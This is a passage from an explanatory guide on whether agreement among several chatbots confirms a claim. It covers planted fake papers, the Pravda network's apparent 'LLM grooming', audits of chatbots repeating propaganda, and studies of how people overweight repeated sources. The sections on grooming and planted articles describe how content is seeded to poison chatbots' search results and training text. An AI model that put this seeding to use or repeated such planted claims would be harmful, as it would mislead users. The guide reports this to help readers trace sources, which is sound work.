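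The claim also spread to researchers, who cited one of the fake papers in a real medical journal. The journal retracted their article in 2026 after *Nature* asked about it. Until then, a careful user who distrusted unreviewed papers could have found a reviewed one that mentioned the disease. When *Nature* tested ChatGPT in March 2026, the chatbot called bixonimania probably made up, but a few days later it again described the disease as a proposed medical condition. News reports about the hoax have since appeared online, which should make it easier for chatbots that search the web to reject the claim.

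### The dispute over the Pravda network

Unlike Germain and Osmanovic Thunström, the operators of the Pravda network do not want people to find out that their claims are false. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that human readers are not its main audience. Some researchers believe that the operators are trying to influence AI models, a tactic the researchers call "LLM grooming".

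In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story in three ways: neutrally, as if the story were true, and as someone trying to spread it might. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their answers.

Researchers challenged that result in October 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises their study. From Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly while noting that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the uneven quality of information online was probably a bigger problem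 than deliberate grooming, because chatbots tended to use such sites when few other sources were available.

The US public broadcaster NPR ran a third test with NewsGuard in July 2026. This test falls between the other two, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the method in more detail than is usual for such audits.

| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
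|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories, each asked about in three ways | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *Misinformation Review*, October 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, sent from two cities | 5% repeated disinformation |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 false stories, with a neutral and a leading question for each | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |

These rates don't measure the same thing. One-third of NewsGuard's questions in 2025 imitated a propagandist, which few ordinary users do, and its ten chatbots included several that the Harvard study left out. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, along with completely wrong ones. The Harvard study came months after NewsGuard had publicised the problem, and its 13 prompts can't represent every claim in circulation. So 33%, 25% and 5% aren't reliable estimates of the chance that a chatbot is repeating propaganda.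 The chance is presumably much lower on ordinary questions, because these tests chose subjects that propagandists had lied about.

Leading questions don't always produce wrong answers. After Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six rejected the premise. The story had received wide coverage, so the chatbots had plenty of reliable pages to draw on. In an anecdotal test by UTS, ChatGPT and Copilot also dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

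None of this rules out grooming. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence campaigns, found Pravda articles in the Common Crawl archive, so propaganda can reach a model's training text as well as its search results. But an article's presence in the archive doesn't show that a model learned its claims, because developers filter the text and it includes many other accounts of the same event.

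The two explanations also overlap, because someone who wants to influence chatbots will have the most success where there is a data void. According to a working paper by Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Whether or not anyone filled the void on purpose, agreement between chatbots that search the web is weakest as evidence on subjects that few reliable sources have covered.

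### When several chatbots repeat the same story

Average rates don't show how often a second chatbot would have repeated the same false claim, but some individual cases do. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. TechBriefly (2025) lists the six that repeated it as fact: Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Several of them cited Pravda sites. If a user had got the false story from one of the six and then picked a second chatbot at random from the other nine, the chance of hearing it again would have been 56%. In the audit as a whole, chatbots repeated false claims about a third of the time. (This story may have been an unusually bad case, which is perhaps why it got attention.)

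Chatbots had also become more willing to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they responded to every prompt in that audit. Web search improved some answers, but NewsGuard found that it also made chatbots more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news, when reliable reports are still scarce.

Reliable outlets can mislead chatbots too. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. The *Telegraph* and other established news organisations reported on the flights. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Two chatbots and two newspapers could have agreed only because they all relied on the same misreading of the tracking data.

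Full Fact tested chatbots on claims already circulating in Britain, and in August 2026 it reported 39 major errors over five months, on subjects including wars, royal disputes and AI-generated images. One image appeared to show the inside of a Ryanair plane after a passenger had nearly been sucked out of a window. The incident was real, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that the picture didn't match genuine photographs of the damage. Most of the models classified the picture as real.

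Judging a picture depends on more than retrieval, so shared web pages may not explain all of these errors. But retrieval helps to explain why some models later got the answer right, since they cited fact-checks. If three chatbots now agree that the picture is fake because all three found Full Fact's article, their agreement still comes from a single source. It is a good source, though, because Full Fact compared the picture with real photographs.

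### Pages that chatbots wrote

A page that a chatbot cites may have been written by a chatbot. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. The software classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions.

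The detector makes some mistakes. A page written with AI can also be accurate, since a company may have used a chatbot to tidy up facts from its own staff. The study didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so 16% isn't an error rate.

A chatbot may cite a web page that only repeats another chatbot's guess. For example, if a chatbot invents 1911 as the year the bridge opened and a travel site publishes that date without checking it, a second chatbot may find the page and cite it. The second answer seems better supported because it includes a link, but it rests only on the first chatbot's guess. Allaham and Diakopoulos also note that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do, so chatbots may have easier access to the less reliable pages.

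### Listing the pages and tracing their origins

To check whether two chatbots are independent on a question, a user can start by listing the pages each one links to for the specific claim, such as a year or a dose. A long answer may have a dozen links, only one of which concerns that claim.

Some answers have no links. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found no links in 31% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 96% of Perplexity's. Liu and colleagues, who used the chatbots' ordinary websites, found links in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and all of Perplexity's, so the figure depends heavily on the questions and on how researchers access the chatbot. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with web search on, gave no links for most informational questions until they told it to search. It therefore helps to ask the chatbot to search and to link to each source.

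The list will probably be incomplete. Tannenbaum cites a study of about 14,000 conversations in which chatbots had apparently visited pages that they didn't cite. The list may also include pages that don't support the answer. NPR reports that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. A link alone doesn't show that the answer came from that page, so the user has to open each page and find the claim in it.

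The next step is to find out where each page got the claim. Suppose three chatbots agree that the bridge opened in 1911:

| Chatbot | Page it links to | Where that page got the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | A travel blog | Wikipedia |
| Second | Wikipedia | A newspaper article from 1986 |
| Third | The tourist board's website | The same newspaper article |

The user has three chatbots from three companies and three different pages, but only one origin for the year. If the journalist got the year wrong in 1986, all three answers are wrong. A programme from the opening ceremony, found in the town archive, would be a second and better origin.

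Footnotes and phrases such as "according to" often identify a page's source. If a page has neither, the user can search for an unusual phrase or figure from the page, in quotation marks, and look for the earliest result that contains it. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of copying. Two writers who both consulted the archive might well agree on the year, but if they also misspell the engineer's name in the same way, one probably copied the other or both copied a third writer.

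A reputable web page may rely on an unreliable one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A chatbot that cites only Wikipedia could therefore repeat a claim from the network without citing the network.

Sites that look separate can also have one owner. Chinese state media spread a claim that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition against the president. NewsGuard found that Copilot supported the claim by citing an article on AmigoNews.net, an English-language site. According to the French government's agency against foreign interference, employees of Chinese state media run AmigoNews and 12 similar sites. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about the petition, it replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media.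 A chatbot can therefore help trace where a claim came from. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy whom NPR interviewed, recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer. The user should still open the pages it names.

Tracing pages to a common source often fails. Websites can change the date on a page, and the vendors who plant content rewrite it for each site, so a search for an exact phrase may miss the copies. The original may also have disappeared. Four days after Liu and colleagues deleted their planted articles, when the experiment ended, Doubao was still citing some of them.

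### Counting origins instead of chatbots

After tracing the pages as far as possible, the user should count each origin once, however many pages and chatbots repeat it. Two newspapers that quote the same press release share one origin, while two laboratories that each made their own measurement count as two. Pages that give no source are harder to classify. As with Goldman's experts, it is safer to assume that they share an origin until something suggests that their writers worked separately.

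This method slightly undercounts the evidence, because chatbots don't repeat everything they read. Claude didn't accept Germain's ranking, and Perplexity cited Liu and colleagues' articles without repeating what the researchers had planted. Like Barnett's student Chad, a chatbot that sometimes rejects false pages adds some evidence even when it has read the same page as another chatbot. But a user can't tell how carefully either chatbot assessed the page, and shouldn't assume that it did so carefully.

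The quality of an origin matters more than the number of origins. Suppose the man with the painkiller finds that all three chatbots' answers lead back to the official leaflet for his blood pressure tablets. He has only one origin, but the manufacturer has trial data and a regulator has approved the text. Three health blogs, each based on its author's own experience, would be three origins but much weaker evidence. He can also read what the leaflet says about painkillers himself, so he no longer needs the chatbots to agree.

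### Asking again with search turned off

A user can also ask each chatbot the same question in a new chat with web search turned off. If a chatbot has no such setting, telling it to answer without searching usually works. A lack of links in the answer is a sign, though not proof, that the chatbot didn't search.

If both chatbots give 1911 with search on but different years or no year with search off, their agreement probably came from the pages they found, so tracing those pages is worth the effort. If both still give 1911 with search off, the answer doesn't depend only on the pages they retrieved. However, the same newspaper article, or pages that copied it, may have been in both models' training text.

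The check can't help with anything that happened after a model's training ended, such as last week's news. It is also less useful for obscure facts, because without search the model may only be guessing. The user should therefore not prefer the answer without search when the two differ. For a new drug warning or a change in the law, the answer with search is usually better, and the user should check the page it is based on.

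## Why people take agreeing chatbots for independent confirmation

A user who traces three chatbots' answers to one newspaper article should count them as one source, not three. Psychologists have found that many people don't make this correction, even when they can see that reports share a source. Most of this research used news reports and social media posts rather than chatbots. Chatbot users often can't see a shared source, because it may be training text or a page that none of the chatbots link to.

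### Several reports, one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five online experiments with 240 people each. In the first, participants read short, invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read a favourable article and an unfavourable one. Two other groups read four favourable articles and one unfavourable one. The favourable articles each cited a different expert in one of these groups and all cited the same expert in the other. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

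Compared with one article on each side, four articles raised agreement by 15 points when they cited four experts and by 13 points when they all cited the same expert. If people had counted experts instead of articles, the second increase would have been close to zero.

The participants had not overlooked the names, which looked like blue hyperlinks in the text. When the researchers asked which experts the articles had cited, people did far better than chance, and the result was the same among those who made no mistakes at all. The other four experiments varied the set-up:

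| What people read | Gain from four different sources | Gain from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| The news articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| The news articles, read by people who had just said that different sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
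| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

Every favourable essay about the tax contained the same six facts, so readers learned nothing new from the later ones. Asking people to pick out the sources before giving their rating helped only a little. The three-point gap could be due to chance, although it was clearer when Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

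In the fourth experiment, people first said which they would find more believable, articles that each cite their own source or articles that all cite the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose the single source. The table shows only the half who gave the right answer. They still gave most of the credit to the repeated expert. (There were only about 40 of them in each group, so the six-point gap may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant.)

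People did much better with the bear, understanding that four articles quoting one pupil who saw it amount to one sighting. Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton similarly found that people gave less weight to three friends' poor opinion of a restaurant when all three had heard about it from a fourth. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check just by looking. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether two drugs are safe together, can't be answered that way either.

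### When people do discount

Another possible explanation for the equal ratings is that people undervalue four different experts rather than overvalue one expert cited four times. Economists who forecast the same economy may all use the same government statistics, so a reader could reasonably doubt that four of them are independent.

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested this in 2022 with opinion polls. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes how they showed people made-up Twitter posts in which news outlets reported who would win an election. When the posts made clear that the pollsters had worked separately and collected their own data, people found four polls more convincing than one poll reported four times. When it was unclear whether the sources were independent, people no longer found the four polls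 more convincing.

Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, tried to extend this to 12 real claims, such as the claim that narcissists are more politically engaged. Participants rated each claim, read four posts that all supported or all opposed it, and rated it again. Four people sharing four different news reports changed participants' minds no more than four people sharing the same report.

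The researchers suspected that the four faces and names had distracted readers from the sources, so they repeated the experiment with a single person writing all four posts. The results were almost identical. Readers discounted a shared source only in a third experiment, in which the people posting discussed the source and made it clear that it had shaped their opinion, rather than just attaching the same link.

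People also differ in whether they favor independent sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims, and nearly all moved toward whatever the posts agreed on. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% consistently gave more weight to posts with independent sources.

Connor Desai and colleagues also found a limit to the illusion. Their participants saw one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, three at a time. The first three raised confidence by a similar amount whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising only in the group that saw a new expert in each post. The pattern was the same when the posts opposed the crops. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer usually compares two or three answers, and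 at that number participants in this experiment had not yet begun to discount a repeated source.

### Counting one estimate several times

These experiments can't show exactly how much weight a repeated source deserves, because there is no correct degree of confidence in Japan's economy. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) used a task with a calculable answer. They use "correlation neglect" to mean treating overlapping information as if each piece were separate.

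Participants had to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate. One group of participants received all four estimates. The other group received A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries. Each intermediary had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained this arrangement, so participants could work out that A's estimate affected all four numbers.

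In one round, the container held 46,422 items. These are the numbers from that round, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computers' estimates | 12,300 | 32,200 | 49,800 | 61,300 | 38,900 |
| The numbers that the second group saw | 12,300 | 22,300 | 31,100 | 36,800 | 25,600 |

A participant in the second group could recover B's estimate by doubling 22,300 and subtracting 12,300, and could do the same for C and D. This would lead them to 38,900, the first group's typical answer. If they averaged the four visible numbers instead, they would get 25,600, because A's low estimate would count several times. The second group's typical answer was 32,000, about halfway between those figures.

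Enke and Zimmermann scored each person over ten such rounds, where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The typical score was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, with 47 people in each. Tripling the payment for accurate answers left the score at 0.65, and people did no better in later rounds. Scores were split, with roughly one person in six correcting almost perfectly and most of the others coming close to ignoring the overlap.

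In another version, three of the four numbers were independent estimates that the intermediaries had multiplied by 1.5. Almost everyone corrected for that, so people weren't just taking every number at face value. They seem to find it easier to undo a distortion within one report than to notice that several reports contain the same information. Similarly, a chatbot user may allow for each chatbot's tendency to sound too confident and still count one web page twice when two chatbots rely on it.

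### When repetition is evidence

It can be reasonable to give a source extra weight because several people cite it. If four journalists could have called any economist and all called the same one, they may know that she is good at her job. Yousif and colleagues raise this objection to their own first experiment, and used student essays in the second because students are poor judges of economists. But students might still cite the source whose arguments they find most persuasive. In earlier studies reviewed by Connor Desai and colleagues, people who saw one expert cited repeatedly often took this as a sign that the expert was especially credible.

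A few journalists' careful choices may be enough to establish that the economist is good, so that another journalist's choice adds little, as with Coady's followers of a well-chosen meteorologist. This could explain why confidence levelled off in the experiment with genetically modified crops.

But the defence justifies giving a repeated expert only some extra weight, usually much less than four experts would deserve if each had examined the question separately. It also can't excuse the errors in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, because the intermediaries there followed a fixed rule and made no choices.

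People can reasonably treat agreement as a sign of accuracy when those who agree have judged separately. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations and mathematical arguments to show that people whose estimates are close together tend to be more accurate and more competent, provided that the estimates are independent and don't all lean the same way. In six experiments, 1,197 British participants drew this conclusion about others who agreed. The inference is therefore useful in many everyday situations. Chatbots' answers often violate both conditions, since their errors are correlated and tend toward the same popular wrong answers.

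Chatbots also select their sources to some extent, but chatbots from two companies still used Thomas Germain's article about hot-dog eating. When two models learned the same error from training text, there may have been no meaningful selection, because developers filter that text in bulk and don't check each claim.

### Panels of AI advisers

The experiments so far involve human sources or simple computer estimates. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to several AI advisers at once. Each of their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered each case, read the advice, and then answered again.

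The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that makes a prediction by checking a series of facts about the case, such as whether the person is married. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the main reasons for each tree's prediction. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The trees had all learned from samples of the same 500 cases, although participants saw them as separate advisers.

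In the main experiment, 260 of the participants had one, three or five advisers. Before reading any advice, they were right 64% of the time. On the income task, people with three advisers gave final answers that were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

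Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect than how many there were. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their first answer differed from that of most of the three advisers.

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three agreed and were right | Two of three agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
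| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People switched far more often when the advisers were unanimous, but they were not much better at telling right advice from wrong. On two of the three tasks, they gave in to a wrong unanimous panel slightly more often than to a right one. (These rates come from a small number of cases per person, so differences of a few points mean little.)

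Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance. It still tended to raise accuracy, because unanimous advisers were right more often than the participants were. But it also led participants who were initially right to give up their answers. On questions about incomes, they did so about four times in five when all three advisers contradicted them.

A single dissenting adviser weakened the effect on two of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when all five agreed and 38% of the time when one dissented. On the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. On the income task, they were 88% and 74%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

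Less conformity didn't always improve judgement. When people started with a wrong answer about reoffending, they corrected it 68% of the time if all five advisers were right, but only 35% of the time if four were right and one dissented. People who started with the right answer were no more likely to keep it when one adviser dissented.

When five advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, and people became less confident on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, which some participants mentioned in their comments. However, people with five advisers did not rate the advice as significantly more confusing than people with one did. A three-to-two vote also contains little information, so people may have had little to gain from it.

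The participants' comments suggest several reasons for following a majority. Some thought the majority was more likely to be correct, some felt pressure to go along with it, and others had decided to count votes. When Tsuchiya and Baba made the advisers seem more human to another 88 participants, by giving them names, faces and a conversational tone, people followed the advice about as often as before.

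### Agents that share a model

Decision trees at least differ in how they reach their predictions, whereas the advisers in the experiment summarised in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) were all the same model. Lee and Lee had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual statement and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before each discussion and after each of its four rounds.

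In one group, all three agents argued against the participant's opinion throughout. In a second group, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third, only one agent opposed it at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On the factual statements, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant. The difference from the group whose supporters changed sides was 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is medium to large for a psychology experiment. Opinions changed least when only one agent dissented. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values.

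Unanimity also raised confidence quickly. By the middle of the discussion, participants facing three opponents were 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more confident than those facing one. In the group whose supporters changed sides, confidence rose later but ended higher than in the group with one constant opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that people may experience gradual agreement as accumulating evidence, even if the agents have no new information.

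The study's design makes it hard to attribute all of this to agreement. Three opponents can offer more arguments than one, so participants may have been responding partly to the extra arguments. The measure of opinion change also counts movement in either direction, and some participants became surer of their original opinion, particularly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and seemed to be working together.

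That reaction shows that people can become suspicious of agreement when they notice signs of a common origin. But repetitive wording is an unreliable sign, because two chatbots can phrase the same error quite differently and one model can write in several styles.

Tianqi Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups* (2025). According to Tsuchiya and Baba, people in that study saw AI as a tool for calculating or searching, so they did not take agreement among several agents as a sign of greater reliability. A group of agents could still influence them through social pressure. The study used social issues that have no correct answer, while Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks had one. Lee and Lee's results suggest the same distinction, since agreement moved opinions more on facts than on values. The man with the painkiller is asking about a fact, so he is probably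 more like the people in Tsuchiya and Baba's and Lee and Lee's experiments than those in Song's.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, come closest to isolating the effect of agreement that carries no information. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge, with advice from GPT-5.1, whether used-car prices were reasonable. The model assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, but only half also saw the other two.

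The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. The fraction from Bayes' rule was therefore 1, and agreement was worthless as evidence. It persuaded people anyway:

| | Verdicts agreed, but hidden | Verdicts agreed, and visible |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the overall verdict when it was right | 71% | 80% |
| Rejected the overall verdict when it was wrong | 37.5% | 25% |

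Showing participants the separate verdicts had no effect when the verdicts disagreed. Participants who could see the verdicts agree were about four points more accurate than those who could not, because they followed the AI more often and it was right three times out of four. But they caught only two-thirds as many of its errors.

People in this experiment had some reason to treat agreement as informative. It usually is in ordinary life, and participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that agreement carried no information here. Photographs and specifications are also different evidence, even if one model judges both. The result shows that people expect agreement to be informative before they find out whether it is.

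### Making the common origin explicit

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that chatbots share a model, training text or web pages makes them discount the chatbots' agreement. In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues still listed varying the independence of the sources as future research. Any advice on how to stop people from treating agreeing chatbots as independent confirmation therefore relies on experiments with other kinds of sources.

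Those experiments suggest that general warnings do little. In one of Yousif and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants already knew that different sources are more believable, but most of the illusion remained. Higher pay didn't help in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment either, so urging people to try harder may not help much.

Directing people's attention to the overlap works much better. Enke and Zimmermann added a short hint telling participants to think carefully about what the intermediaries do and what that implies for their estimates. The typical score for neglecting the overlap fell from 0.68 to 0.09, and to 0 when the instructions advised people to average the computers' original estimates. Most participants could evidently do the arithmetic but hadn't realised they needed to.

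Telling people explicitly how the sources formed their opinions can also be enough to make them discount the agreement. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, which Alister and colleagues cite, people who learned that several sources had served on the same committee gave the group no more weight than a single source.

This suggests that chatbot users would benefit from writing down where each answer came from before deciding how much to trust it. A user who writes "One newspaper article from 1986 gives the date as 1911, and three chatbots repeat it" is less likely to count the same source three times than one who writes "Three chatbots say 1911." Someone advising a relative or a client can help by naming the page the chatbots share, since a general remark that chatbots often use similar sources leaves the other person to work out whether it applies to this answer.

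Chatbot companies could make it easier to recognize when agreeing answers aren't independent. Lee and Lee propose that systems with several agents show whether the agents share tools, memory or search results, and indicate when they reuse the same evidence. They haven't tested whether such labels change what people believe. Alister and colleagues' results suggest that a label would have to be prominent and specific, because readers paid little attention to a shared source when four posts only linked to it.

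The influence of shared training text is harder to show, because nobody can point to the passage where two models learned the same mistake. A user can still consider whether the question involves a common misconception.

People can also discount agreement too much. Alister and colleagues note that people may dismiss agreement among climate scientists because they wrongly believe that the scientists all depend on each other. A warning that chatbots share training text could lead users to dismiss chatbot agreement in the same way, even though agreement between two leading chatbots still lowers the risk of error somewhat.

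## What to do when chatbots disagree

When two chatbots give answers that can't both be true, a user can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the subject. Agreement never gives the user that certainty. In the earlier worked example, two chatbots were each right 80% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.4. The probability that the first chatbot's answer was right rose from 80% to 92% when the two agreed and fell to 41% when they disagreed.

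| Out of 1,000 questions | Chatbots agree | Chatbots disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 766 | 234 |
| First answer right | 704 | 96 |
| First answer wrong | 62 | 138 |

Disagreement changes the user's confidence more than agreement does because it is rarer. The user's confidence must still average 80% after the second answer, so a gain of 12 points from agreement on 77% of questions has to balance a loss of 39 points from disagreement on the other 23%. If the chatbots were mostly guessing, they would usually disagree, and agreement would change the user's confidence more.

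In the example, the first chatbot makes 200 errors, and the second disagrees with it on 138 of them, or 69%. Someone who looked up the answer whenever the two disagreed would need about 1.7 searches to find each error, compared with five if they looked up answers at random.

About four in ten disagreements (96 of 234) are false alarms, in which the first answer was right. Switching to the second answer doesn't help, since it is right equally often. In the remaining 42 cases, both chatbots are wrong in different ways. A disagreement therefore identifies an answer worth checking without indicating which chatbot is right.

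Real models may expose fewer errors than this. For the chatbots in the example, the earlier calculation gave only 48% on yes-or-no questions. Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of the better model's mistakes about false claims that a second model exposed. It averaged 39% to 43% when classifiers read the models' internal activations. With the models' own yes-or-no answers, a typical pair exposed 16% on one set of claims, 3% on another and 1% on a third, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything.

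A second model can expose some errors that asking the same chatbot again would miss. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes an automatic warning for wrong answers that the first model gave with certainty. A second model reads the answer, and software measures how unlikely each piece of text is according to that model. Ordinary chatbots don't offer this measurement, but a user can get a cruder version by asking a second chatbot the same question without showing it the first answer.

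*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which disagreement between two models happened to reveal a mistake. Developers were using a model to translate software, and one faulty translation had passed their checks. They found it only because they tried another model to save money, and the second model behaved differently on that piece of the program.

### When the answers only seem to conflict

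Two different answers can both be right. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) looked at how ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions varied. They asked each question in two conversations, then followed up with a paraphrase in one and "Is it a correct answer?" in the other. Comparing the replies gave them 60 pairs of answers. The differences were of five kinds, and in only one of these did the main answer change. In the other four, one reply gave more details, gave different details, explained the same details more fully or just used other words. Differences in wording were the most common.

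Differences in detail can still matter, as when only one answer about the painkiller mentions kidney disease. The table lists the common reasons answers differ, each with an example and a question that helps to identify it.

| Why the answers differ | Example | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The painkiller is "fine for a few days" or "not for long-term use" | "Is a few days' use safe, yes or no?" |
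| Date | One passport fee is this year's and the other is last year's | "From what date does this fee apply?" |
| Assumptions | One answer about the painkiller takes healthy kidneys for granted | "What have you assumed about me that I didn't tell you?" |
| Scope | One length for the bridge includes the approach roads | "What exactly does this figure include?" |
| Informed people differ | One answer recommends a blood test for prostate cancer to a healthy man of 60, and the other advises against it | "Do medical organisations disagree about this, and why?" |
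| Real conflict | The bridge opened in 1911 or in 1921 | "Which document gives this year for the opening?" |

It helps to write each answer as a single sentence about the same thing, place and date. If the sentences could both be true together, the answers don't conflict.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, et al., 2025) describes a participant who had to work out whether Tesla's first car debuted before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the inconsistency, asked about individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the correct answer. Tesla unveiled the car in 2006 and began deliveries in 2008, and Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the answer depends on what counts as a debut. Asking what each year referred to would have cleared this up faster.

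A follow-up question works best when the user asks it in the chat that produced the answer and doesn't mention the other chatbot, because mentioning it would act as pushback. Even then, a model can invent a plausible way to reconcile two answers, for example that workers finished the bridge in 1911 but it officially opened in 1921. Such an explanation needs checking like any other claim.

When informed people disagree, more fact-checking won't produce a single right answer. Two chatbots that give conflicting advice about whether a man should be screened for prostate cancer may give a more accurate picture than two that both recommend it. He has to weigh the chance of finding a dangerous cancer early against the risk of treatment he doesn't need, and a doctor can discuss how these apply to him.

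### How people respond to conflicting answers

Lee, Son and colleagues also tested how people use conflicting answers. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages that supposedly came from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The table shows how many people changed their answer to the one that all or most of the passages gave.

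| What people read | Started wrong, passages favoured the right answer | Started right, passages favoured the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched | 18 of 19 switched |
| Three passages, one of which dissented | 27 of 38 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

A dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. One dissenting adviser had a similar effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's study. Disagreement kept some people from accepting a false answer and others from correcting their own mistake.

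People who read conflicting passages also rated the assistant as less capable. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many passages were right, those people did somewhat better on questions about the text, including its main answer. This benefit was clear with two passages but not with three. With three, some readers counted how often each answer appeared, and one was confident that the answer was Germany because it had come up twice.

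Other readers chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that fitted what they already knew. These were poor ways to choose here, because the researchers had given the two passages parallel arguments, one about British universities and the other about German ones. One participant thought their original answer might be correct because one of the two passages supported it. Disagreement can thus let people keep the answer they prefer and feel that it has support. The experiment used only one question, so the size of these effects could be quite different on other subjects.

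Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied contradictions within a single answer. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and replies from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and a few of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

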